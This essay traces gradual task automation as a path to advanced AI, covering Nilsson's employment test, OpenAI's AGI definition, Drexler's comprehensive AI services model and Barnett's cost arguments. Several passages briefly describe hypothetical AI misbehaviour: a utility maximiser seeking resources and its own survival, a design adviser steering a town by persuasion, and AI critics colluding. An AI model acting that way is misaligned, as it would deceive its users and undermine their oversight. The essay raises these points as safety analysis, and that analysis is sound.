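# Gradual Automation of Human Tasks as a Route to Advanced AI

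## Tasks, jobs and two pictures of how advanced AI could arrive

The gradual automation of human tasks could be one route to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies hand paid work to machines one task at a time, wherever that saves money or improves the result, until few tasks remain that only people can do. Nobody has to set out to build an artificial mind. AI researchers disagree about whether such a piecemeal process could end in general machine intelligence. Economists and sociologists study what happens along the way, as people lose work and with it some of their ties to one another.

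### One job and its ten tasks

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as translating a letter. A job is a bundle of tasks. Take the person who organises conferences. West Virginia University's *Meeting, Convention, and Event Planners*, a careers page built on US Department of Labor data, lists 21 duties for that occupation, and they condense into about ten tasks:

| Task | Result | What the work requires |
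|---|---|---|
| Find out what the client wants | A brief | Conversation |
| Draw up the programme and budget | An agenda with costs | A computer |
| Compare hotels, caterers and other suppliers | A choice of supplier | A computer |
| Negotiate with them | A signed contract | Conversation |
| Inspect the venue | A decision that it will do | Presence in the building |
| Apply for fire and health permits | The permits | A computer |
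| Publicise the event | Brochures and announcements | A computer |
| Register participants | A list of who is coming | A computer |
| Run the event on the day | An event without disasters | Presence in the building |
| Check the bills | Correct payments | A computer |

Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Software that takes registrations, answers routine questions and produces the final list has automated registration. Augmentation means a machine helps a person do a task better. A planner who asks an AI model to compare twelve hotels and then picks one is still choosing the supplier. Whether work counts as automated or augmented depends on how finely it is divided into tasks. In contract work, for example, a machine may fully automate the drafting but only make the negotiation easier.

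Automating a task also falls far short of automating a job. A planner who hands over all six computer tasks in the table still has four left. But the employer may now need two planners instead of five, so people can lose jobs even though no machine can do an entire job.

*Strong AI* is a single system with general abilities at or above the human level. (Philosophers use the phrase differently, for a machine that really has a mind.) *Advanced AI* is one or more AI systems that can together do nearly all the tasks people do for pay, at least as well as people do. A thousand separate programs that together ran every office, kitchen and building site would be advanced AI, even if none of them was strong AI.

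### The mind-building picture and the task-by-task picture

The older idea of how advanced AI will arrive is that researchers build something like a mind, which then does the work. The founders of the field thought this way. Nilsson (2010), a history of AI by Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion of writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. The goal is usually called *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, though people use the term loosely. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives a road map to AGI that follows a child's development from birth to adulthood. It contrasts AGI with "narrow" systems such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. IBM's quiz-show winner Watson would have needed so much reprogramming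 for insurance or call-centre work that the paper compares it to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

In the task-by-task picture, firms automate whichever tasks are profitable to automate, and general ability is the accumulated result. Their main motive is to cut costs. The AI researchers Pat Hayes and Ken Ford objected that the world has no shortage of human cognition and so no need to automate all of it. Nilsson replied that machines might do the same work more cheaply, and that this would be reason enough for people to keep building them.

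The economist Robin Hanson supplied the best-known image of the process, which Nilsson reports at length. Hanson pictures every task as a spot on a landscape, with the tasks where people have the greatest advantage over machines, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing, on the highest ground. Machines do the tasks that are under water, and the water rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. Machines replace people at the newly flooded tasks, but because machines do those tasks well, the tasks still above water become more valuable. If software handles registrations, for example, an event planner can run more events, so her skill at calming a furious keynote speaker earns her more. Hanson thought the water might eventually cover everything, although automation could also create new tasks on high ground.

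*What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of AI, argues that a collection of narrow programs would not amount to intelligence. If a team combined the best narrow programs of the day, the resulting "Kludge AI" would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The essay concedes that individual humans have much the same profile. But the Kludge AI would lack the capacity to solve a fairly arbitrary problem in an unfamiliar setting, or to apply what it learned in one domain to another.

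This is a good objection to stopping at a heap, but it is weaker against a process that continues, because firms would also pay to automate the work of studying a new task and writing or training a system to do it. The engineer Eric Drexler built his model of comprehensive AI services around that point. In his model, general intelligence is a growing collection of AI services. The objection's strength therefore depends on whether the collection comes to include the ability to learn new tasks. In a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed game playing, theorem proving, language understanding and other abilities that researchers had programmed separately, and asked whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI. He told the students they would have to wait and see.

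The systems of 2026 fit neither picture neatly. A handful of laboratories that want to build AGI train very large general models, and thousands of firms apply those models to whichever tasks are profitable. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), a report on the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, describes a single product with features of both pictures. Before Astra, companies mostly connected AI to their software through a purpose-built link for each program. Astra operates the screen as an employee would, so it doesn't need these links, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the bottleneck.

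Which picture is right still affects how people can tell that advanced AI is coming. If it is a mind built in a laboratory, they can watch the laboratory, and its arrival may have a clear date. With gradual automation, the evidence is in payrolls and purchasing decisions, and no single buyer decides the outcome. AI may take over a great deal of work before anyone agrees that advanced AI has arrived.

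### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a program must pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test", in which programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of jobs on a list that machines can do acceptably.

The Foresight Institute's blog post *robo habilis* reprints Nilsson's sample of 22 occupations from America's Job Bank, an official catalogue of more than 1,500. The sample begins with meeting planner and includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since people do all of them.

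MIRI notes that Nilsson, in the same article, first required machines to do the jobs and then required only that they be *able* to automate them, partly because many current jobs will vanish for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. This separates what AI can do from what employers use it for, and the two can differ for years.

MIRI also suggested running the test by writing a vocational exam for each job, modelled on the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence, and having machines sit them all. MIRI admits that this standard is a little unfair, since no single human could pass a long list of such exams. A more practical worry is that exams favour skills that are easy to examine. An examiner could grade an event planner's budget in a minute, but would find it harder to grade how she handles a flooded ballroom, and that may be the part of the job her clients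 pay for.

Measures of automation also depend on whether they count tasks or whole jobs. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and machines can do any given task with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Machines can then do 90% of all tasks, but they can do every task in only about 35% of jobs (0.9¹⁰). The gap is smaller if the hard tasks are concentrated in a few occupations. Still, the number of fully automated jobs can stay low for a long time while machines take over most of the work within jobs, then rise quickly as the last tasks are automated.

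Nilsson wanted his test to be passed by "general-purpose, educable systems" rather than a thousand special-purpose programs. According to the article's abstract, which Adams and colleagues reprint, these systems would start with a modest set of built-in abilities and be able to learn any of thousands of jobs. He had held this view for a decade. In 1995 he asked for "habile" systems, able to learn to use tools as people do. In 1996 he challenged researchers to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. In that challenge, which he quotes in his history, he argued that the robot would have to plan and learn because its builders could not foresee and program for everything people in the building might reasonably ask it to do.

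The score does not reflect this preference. A company with 1,500 separate programs and a company with one educable system could both reach *M/N* = 1 on the same list. The difference between them would show only when someone added a new job to the list. Nilsson thus took his measure of progress from the task-by-task picture, even though his research programme came from the mind-building one. Later definitions have mostly kept his measure.

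### AGI as paid work

Others had defined machine intelligence by the human work it could replace before Nilsson did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 1997 definition from international security, under which AGI must be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The most influential version comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, under which AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

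OpenAI's definition resembles Nilsson's employment test but differs in three ways. It requires systems to do better work than people, whereas Nilsson required only acceptable work. It sets a threshold, "most", in place of his sliding fraction. It also weights jobs by economic value instead of counting them equally, so a financial examiner presumably counts for more than a dishwasher. The word "systems" leaves open whether one machine or many must meet the standard, so the definition is compatible with either picture.

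The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* lists several problems with this measure. It is unclear which humans the systems must outperform, how to value a job, and whether anyone can measure performance before firms put the systems to work, or if law and ethics slow their use. Nilsson partly addresses the deployment problem by considering what machines are able to do, which a trial can show, rather than what they have actually automated. Valuing jobs is harder than it looks, because the price of a task tends to fall once machines do it cheaply. The task's share of "economically valuable work" then falls too, so the measure gives less weight to the tasks where AI has succeeded.

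Money has depended on the answers to these questions. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft long included a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause's changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 reporters revealed that the two companies had agreed on a financial criterion, systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they dropped the clause. The profit criterion was a poor substitute for the one in OpenAI's charter. Profit depends on competition as well as capability, so a firm can earn a fortune from a narrow product that nobody else sells, while a system that does everyone's job may earn little if several competitors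 offer the same.

By then the companies' leaders had become less enthusiastic about the term AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissing self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". But in September 2026, Brockman closed the briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term. The newsletter Tech Trenches makes the more useful complaint that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. A high score would not have shown that the model met the charter's definition of AGI,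 since GDPval grades single tasks and not jobs that someone holds for months, but it would have been evidence about work, which the definition concerns.

### Three questions that people run together

People tend to treat three questions as one in public argument: whether automating tasks leads to advanced AI, whether it harms society before then, and whether anyone should limit it. Those who expect advanced AI also tend to expect ruin and want a ban, while those who doubt the technology tend to dismiss the other two questions.

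Nilsson (1984) expected machines to cut the need for human labour drastically. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, he rejected the reassuring view that AI resembles earlier technologies and will not reduce the total number of jobs, because he thought it underrated what AI could become. Yet in another paper on employment and income, he argued that people should welcome this change enthusiastically, since most would rather do something other than their present jobs. He was more guarded in a later history of the field, writing that people who lose their jobs to machines must find others or risk having none, and that society will need ways to share the wealth that machines create.

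Other combinations of views are just as coherent. A trade unionist may doubt that invoicing software will add up to general intelligence and still fight it, because the clerk it replaces loses her colleagues as well as her wage. An economist may accept that machines will take nearly every task, and that some towns will suffer badly, but oppose a tax on automation because she thinks it would cost those towns more than it saved them. The questions also call for different evidence. Whether automating tasks gradually leads to advanced AI depends on how the systems work and what it costs to extend them. Studies of people who lost work can show whether automation harms society. Whether to limit automation depends on both answers, on how well the available limits work, and on how much one values cheaper goods relative to steadier communities.

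### AI in December 2026

By December 2026 one general model could do a large part of the meeting planner's computer work. Franzen reports that GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, fills in online forms, keeps customer records and calendars, works through spreadsheets and turns web research into finished documents and emails. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. It can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and it helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. At its release, Fried thought it was still unclear how often the model would make critical errors in real work. The model also cannot inspect the ballroom, because it works through a screen and has no body.

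## Drexler's model: general intelligence from many AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected breadth like GPT-6 Astra's to come from many systems, each built for its own kind of work and able to call on the others. He called this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had led many readers to think of advanced AI as one powerful agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Drexler wanted to show that AI could become just as capable without taking that form.

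### How the collection grows

Drexler starts with how AI systems are made. Researchers devise algorithms and training methods, developers use these to build products, and the products provide services, which are tasks done for clients. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the software that recognises pedestrians serves the software that steers.

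Developers can also combine services. A car that takes spoken directions needs speech recognition, language interpretation, vision and planning, and its developers can reuse parts they have tested in other products. All this describes the ordinary software industry, and such a collection of services would stop growing when developers stopped adding to it.

A collection of AI services becomes general when it includes the service of building new services. To build a service, people now interpret the client's request, ask about whatever is unclear, suggest a design, build and test it, watch how it performs and upgrade it. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too. The same goes for the tasks of AI research, so AI could speed up its own improvement. A client who needs something that no existing system can do would then get a new system. The collection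 would approach coverage of every task without having to reach it, and no single system in it would need a general mind.

### Learning, competence and what lies inside a service

People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can do. Drexler thinks that discussions of AI confuse these two things. He imagines a brilliant scientist who takes a drug that stops her forming long-term memories. She would learn nothing more, but her colleagues would still recognise her intelligence when she solved their problems.

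AI developers routinely separate a system's training from its use. They train the system, freeze it and release it, and the released version can work for months without changing. Cars in a self-driving fleet, for example, send their experience to a central developer, who trains a better driving system and sends it back as a download, so the cars don't each have to learn to drive. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and the cost of training is spread across the fleet.

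Nilsson wanted one educable system that would learn its jobs much as a person does. In Drexler's model, the learning happens outside the system that does the job, and that system can be a fixed product that people tested before its release. Only the collection of services as a whole has to be general, and no service has to rewrite itself.

Drexler also separates a service from its implementation, the system that produces it. He starts with a useful behaviour and asks what could produce it, rather than starting with a complex system and asking how it will behave. A superb translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, so its implementation could be vast. The service would still be limited to taking in text and returning a translation, after which the task is over.

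Defining services by behaviour alone makes the model hard to refute, because a general model that translates letters then counts as an AI service, and so does an agent that runs a company for its owner. Drexler more or less accepts this. He writes that the "C" in CAIS is in effect the same as the "G" in AGI, and that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide services beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. Evidence can still settle whether people will supply all these services with many specialised systems or a few general ones, and which will arrive first.

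### Many services and a single maximiser

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that maximises a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Such a system might seek money, computers and its own survival because they would help it reach a higher number. Drexler disputes an assumption that was common in discussions of AI safety, that any collection of highly capable AI systems would amount to one such maximiser, and calls the case for it extraordinarily weak.

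The assumption relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, the agent always picks the action with the highest expected value of some fixed function *u*. Drexler points out that this condition is easy to meet. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes meets it, with a constant *u*, and so does a system that acts only once, because one choice cannot contradict another. A translation program can therefore count as perfectly rational without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given.

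Several rational systems also do not combine into one larger rational system. There is no standard way to merge their utility functions, and game theory has many cases in which every party acts rationally but all end up worse off than they could have been, as when two firms keep undercutting each other until neither makes a profit. Clients can benefit from rivalry between systems by asking one for a plan and a competitor for the flaws in it, which is useful only if the two are separate agents.

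Drexler's model shows that a collection of AI services need not behave as an agent, but not that it won't. He concedes that people could assemble services into an agent, and that competitive pressure could produce agents nobody planned, as evolution did. Critics add that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly into smaller ones, so whoever does them has to keep track of the whole task.

### Routing a request to the nearest service

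A client with ten thousand services to choose from needs a way to find the right one. Drexler suggests thinking of tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor. A general translation service is a large tile, and a patent translation service is a small one. Uncovered areas represent tasks for which nobody has built a service yet.

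Engineers could also build such a space. Neural networks already turn pictures, sentences and products into vectors, which are lists of tens to thousands of numbers, and similar things get similar lists. A network could do the same for requests and services, and then send each request to the service with the nearest vector. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a request *q* and a service *s*, both scaled to length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

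*q · s = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ*

Identical vectors score 1, and two random vectors with many entries score close to 0. Suppose, for simplicity, that only three features matter: language, law and pictures. A planner's request to translate a Portuguese hotel contract becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Service | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| General translation | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Legal translation | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
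| Photo captioning | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |

The request goes to legal translation. If no service had come close, it would have fallen into a gap between the tiles. To fill such gaps, Drexler adds systems that can train a new service on demand, and behind those, research and development systems that can search for new designs, training methods and data. He treats these systems as very large tiles that respond slowly and cost more on first use. The delay limits how general the collection would be in practice. For example, a planner whose ballroom has flooded needs an answer in minutes and can't wait until next week for a new system.

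Part of Drexler's evidence that this kind of matching works on a large scale is that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used it to recommend products among billions of items and customers. The underlying algorithm could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds, on one processor. But a poor recommendation does a shopper little harm, and the service nearest to a task can still get a contract's cancellation clause wrong. Drexler proposes taking account of how well each service has performed each task, so that distance in the space predicts performance. Someone then has to grade the work, which is much easier for a translated contract than for a business strategy.

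### Broad systems as managers

Most jobs need several services at once, and Drexler's model for combining them is a company. The manager of a chemical plant depends on organic chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and sales staff, but needs only a little of each specialist's knowledge to coordinate them. Specialists can also train in parallel, one in finance while another learns chemistry. A broadly capable AI system would act like the manager, dividing up the job, passing the pieces to narrower systems and combining the results.

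Drexler found a similar division of labour inside a neural network. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues described a translation system with thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all had the same design but came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning during training. This supports Drexler's view that broad ability rests on specialised parts. It also shows that the parts need not be separate products, because the researchers trained them together as one model.

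Later researchers have also explored how general ability could be spread over many systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) sets out a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general ability arises among many AI agents with complementary skills. This would depend on common standards that let the agents work together, and on how cheaply firms could deploy them, since high costs would keep the network of agents sparse. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) recommends specialised modules under a coordinating system as a more attainable way to get the benefits people expect from AGI.

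Coordination has turned out to be the hard part. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model of teams to show how members with different skills can form a team more capable than any of them alone. But it reports that in practice, teams of AI agents have severe trouble communicating and staying aligned with one another. A single model that does the whole job avoids much of this trouble.

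### How to split up a design job

Drexler's fullest example is engineering design. It is a demanding test for him, because a good design system must model the world, form plans and talk with people, and those are the abilities that Bostrom thought could make a superintelligent adviser dangerous. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. Under Drexler's scheme the job would divide roughly like this:

| Subtask | What AI systems do | What people do |
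|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turn talk, sketches and references to other bridges into an informal description | Explain what they want and answer questions |
| Specification | Turn the description into formal requirements, such as span, load and cost | Correct the requirements and settle the limits |
| Generate and test | Propose designs, simulate them, score them and store useful ones in a library | Nothing, unless they want to |
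| Proposal | Explain several options with their costs, benefits and risks | **Choose** one |
| Screening | Compare the design with its competitors and look for ways it could fail | **Check** the findings, as users and regulators |
| Use | Monitor the finished bridge for faults and surprises | Report problems and decide on changes |

None of these systems has the task of improving itself or changing the world to fit a goal. The generator stops once it has produced and scored its candidates, and developers would count time spent on anything else as waste. Consulting the town improves the designs, so it isn't a delay added for safety. Only the town knows whether it would rather have a cheap bridge or a handsome one. Drexler would add a model of what people approve and disapprove of, trained on news, fiction, law and much else. It should catch requirements that nobody thought to mention, such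 as wheelchair access.

The town's choice means little if the system steers it, so Drexler would have developers reward the system for how good a design would be if the town accepted it, regardless of how likely acceptance is. Suppose design A would be worth 10 to the town and has a 50% chance of acceptance, design B would be worth 7 and has a 90% chance, and a rejected design is worth nothing. A system rewarded for results will propose B, because its expected value is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for A. It can also raise its score by making B sound better than it is. Under Drexler's rule, the system will propose A and gain nothing by persuasion, because a design's expected value given acceptance doesn't depend on the probability of acceptance. Drexler admits that the market may not reward such honesty. If developers compete for customers, the adviser with the most appealing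 advice may be the most popular.

The people must also be able to judge what they see. Councillors can compare prices and drawings, but they would need other AI systems to find a weakness in the steelwork, and those systems must not miss the same flaws as the designer. Drexler relies on diverse, competing critics for this, and he thinks collusion among them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

Drexler expects people to generally keep making strategic decisions. Missile defence and high-speed trading leave no time for a human decision, but a strategy unfolds over months or years, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people an excellent set of options. He predicts that senior decision-makers will hold on to their authority. They may well keep it formally, but it could mean little in practice, since an official under pressure could take the first option on the list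 every time.

### The argument that general agents "offer no compelling value"

By an AGI agent Drexler means a single system that has general abilities, modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. He argues that such agents "offer no compelling value", and the argument has seven steps:

1. People value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. (*Assumption about motives*)
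2. No particular service needs every ability. (*Assumption about tasks*)
3. AI will gradually automate the development of new services, until people can get whatever service they ask for. (*Prediction*)
4. Any advance that would make a self-improving agent possible could more easily speed up this development work, and would do so first. (*Prediction*)
5. Developers can test, compare and restrict separate parts more easily than abilities sealed inside one agent. (*Engineering judgement*)
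6. An agent would therefore add risk and little value, and the practical incentives to build one will be weak. (*Prediction*)
7. Developers should keep to the services pattern, and safety guidelines should tell them to. (*Recommendation*)

Drexler states that his model both describes and prescribes. He considers the overlap fortunate, because people adopt safety measures more readily when these suit what they are already doing. But it also makes the argument harder to assess. If step 6 were certain, there would be little need for the guidelines in step 7. In the same chapter, Drexler writes that AGI will probably come about "unless actively prevented", because so many people dream of building it. This is compatible with weak practical incentives to build a general agent, since people build things out of curiosity and ambition as well as for profit. But it also means that weak practical incentives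 don't justify expecting that nobody will build one.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent essays, suggests that he mainly wants readers to see what people could build, and that he is not quite predicting or prescribing. The guide also lists questions he says little about, including when people would want agents anyway and what follows if only a few companies can afford the largest models. This reading fits the essays better than it fits the 2019 report, which makes several plain predictions.

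The argument depends most on step 4, a claim about relative difficulty and cost. Critics have replied that adapting one general model to each new task may be cheaper than building a separate system for each.

### The risks Drexler concedes

Drexler devotes a chapter to the dangers of his own model. Services that can develop any AI system can develop a dangerous agent, and they would make it easier to build one. People who intend harm could also use these services. Drexler hopes AI will also help detect and defend against harmful uses.

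AI services can also cause harm without bad intentions. One person's service may threaten another person's job, business or privacy, even when both have legitimate interests. Some services will please the people they harm, as addictive games and comfortable filter bubbles already did in 2019. Drexler offers no technical remedy for either problem. He regards disruption as a matter for politics, law and economics, and he warns that the questions raised by seductive services may be intractable.

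Drexler is also unsure how to keep connected services from beginning to behave like an agent when nobody designed them to. There is no sharp line at which this happens. People may well build open-ended agents on purpose, for example to make as much money as possible, and he calls the resulting problems particularly difficult.

Because automated development could be fast, Drexler expected failures, abuse and economic disruption to come sooner than most people supposed, and perhaps to be more acute. These problems can arise before AI services cover every task, since a service that does only bookkeeping can put a bookkeeper out of work.

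### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed most of the report chapter by chapter. He concluded that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed very differently from what he expected.

Drexler thought several of his distinctions were still valid. Language models made it even clearer that learning is separate from competence, since they learn from text without acting in the world. Companies were adapting general models to particular roles with extra training and instructions, and getting better and cheaper results on those tasks. The models of human approval that he had proposed now existed, because language models had learned from so much of what people write about one another's conduct.

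Other parts of the model needed revision. Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He judged that this significantly weakened, but did not quite defeat, his argument that combining so many abilities in one system would be needlessly complex. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he now thought people would probably build them. He also worried more about goals. A language model may have none of its own, but it has learned to imitate people, and a suitable prompt can make it play a character who plans to conquer the world. Finally, Drexler found the tiled floor too flat a picture of how systems were coming to work together, and preferred one with more stable patterns of delegation, closer to how an organisation runs.

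These concessions matter more than his favourable overall verdict suggests. The idea of a service still applies after almost any change in technology, because it doesn't specify how the service works internally. The case against general agents depended heavily on the claim that they would be harder to build than a collection of services, and language models weakened that claim.

Drexler has since included general models in his scheme. His later essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* treats the generalist as another specialist, one that directs other models. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that systems with many components have become dominant, and that most products sold as "agentic" organise bounded tasks rather than pursue their own goals.

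Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with having seen, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and had tried for several years to get Claude to make his newsletter archive searchable. This time, it copied the site, installed the software, built the search system and added an interface, all in under an hour. A year earlier, it could do such steps separately but couldn't combine them. Drexler's model depends on this kind of combination, though here one product did everything in response to a single request. Clark next planned to build "lieutenant agents" that would assign work to his other agents while he slept.

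## General models and the cost of automating one more task

How suddenly automation arrives depends largely on the cost of automating one more task. If developers must build a new system for every task, they will start with the most valuable tasks and move to less valuable ones as building gets cheaper. If they can build one general model and adapt it to each task at very little cost, almost every task may become worth automating at about the same time.

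### Barnett's objection to separate services

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI training company Mechanize, agreed with much of Drexler's model but argued in 2023 that it had left readers with a misleading picture, in which developers train a separate system from scratch for each task. That approach might have made sense in 2018, when most training runs were small. It is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because a general model can learn from broad data once and then apply what it learned to almost any task.

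Barnett used invented figures to show how a general model could lower the cost of automating one more task. If automating any one task, such as translation, box stacking or driving, cost $1 trillion, companies would automate the most profitable tasks and leave the rest until economic growth had made them affordable. If a general model instead cost $999 billion, and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but each additional task would cost only $1 billion. Automating a hundred tasks would then cost $1.099 trillion instead of $100 trillion.

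To see what companies would do at these prices, we also need to know what the tasks are worth. Take 100 tasks and let each be worth $2 trillion divided by its rank. The top task is then worth $2 trillion, the second $1 trillion and the hundredth $20 billion. If every task needs its own system, a task is worth automating once the price of a system falls to the task's value:

| Price of one system | Tasks worth automating |
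|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2 (the second only breaks even) |
| $500 billion | 4 |
| $200 billion | 10 |
| $100 billion | 20 |
| $20 billion | 100 |

With a general model, the developer compares the shared cost with the value of all the tasks together:

*2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ $10.37 trillion*

Adapting the model to all 100 tasks uses $0.1 trillion of this, leaving about $10.3 trillion. If the shared cost is higher than that, the developer would lose money however many tasks it automated, so it automates none. If the shared cost is lower, it automates all 100, because even the least valuable task brings in $20 billion and costs only $1 billion to add. Barnett's shared cost of $999 billion is about a tenth of the $10.3 trillion threshold.

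The example assumes that one developer collects the full value of every task. If competition or bargaining left the developer with half, the shared cost would have to fall to about $5.1 trillion, but the number of automated tasks would still jump from zero to 100. That jump depends much more on the assumption that a model able to do the first task can also do the hundredth.

### Generality by degrees

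Barnett himself saw that this assumption was too simple. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general still, so nobody should expect a single moment at which a model becomes general. He guessed that a model that can automate nearly everything would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one that can automate a few valuable tasks. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, that increase would take between eight and seventeen years.

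Suppose instead that developers in the worked example build general ability in ten stages, and each stage lets companies automate the ten next most valuable tasks. If each stage costs $1 trillion, only the first two pay for themselves, so companies automate 20 tasks. At $500 billion they automate 40, at $250 billion 80, and at $190 billion all 100. Companies now automate tasks in groups, and the size of each group depends on how many more tasks each improvement in the general model lets them automate.

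Robin Hanson, who compared automation to rising water, had long expected progress to be gradual. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, explains his term "lumpiness" as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements rather than many small ones. Hanson thinks innovation is rarely very lumpy. He has said that one big AI advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change estimates of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

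*How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019), a response to Drexler, distinguished lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. A service is a large lump if it covers many tasks and would be much less efficient if split up. Some of Drexler's critics expected such lumps because services that need similar faculties would be cheaper to combine. Hanson replied with the history of firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, but most scholars today doubt that unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm does better to buy something than to make it, unless the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or a contract with an outsider would be hard to write.

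This comparison is weaker for general models than for firms. A hotel chain that moves into accounting has to hire accountants and people to manage them. A model already trained on a lot of writing about accounting needs much less to take on another kind of bookkeeping. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that further training alone produced 18 months of improvement. The cost of training that base model is the kind of shared cost Barnett had in mind.

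Hanson's view of innovation has held up better. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models text-based work drawn from more than 6,000 tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. Success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long, and newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts. If models had nearly always succeeded on short tasks and nearly always failed on long ones, each new generation would have suddenly taken over a band of longer tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

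So progress was gradual, as Hanson expected, but it reached a wide range of tasks together, as Barnett expected. This combination can still change offices suddenly. Mertens and colleagues estimate that every 2.7 months, new models match the earlier success rate on tasks twice as long. A 24-hour task is about eight doublings longer than a five-minute one, so at that pace models would reach any given success rate on 24-hour tasks less than two years after reaching it on five-minute tasks. An employer who insists on 95% reliability might see little worth buying for years, and then, within a short period, find that models meet that standard on much of the office's text work. The study covers only tasks on which GPT-4 had predicted that a language model would save at least a tenth of the time, so it can't show whether work with tools, software or other people follows the same pattern.

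### How developers teach a model paid work

Developers now use roughly three steps to teach a model to do work. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the text, and often the images, in an enormous collection. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining is most of what Barnett meant by the shared cost.

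Next the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good work. These come from stronger models and from people, who can be expensive to hire. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters who place lawyers, doctors and engineers with laboratories that need their judgement to teach and grade models.

The last step is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises in a training environment, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Developers give it an exercise, for example making a table of revenue by region from raw figures. The model tries many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make it more likely to do what the better attempts did. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing, so the exercises must be hard but not impossible.

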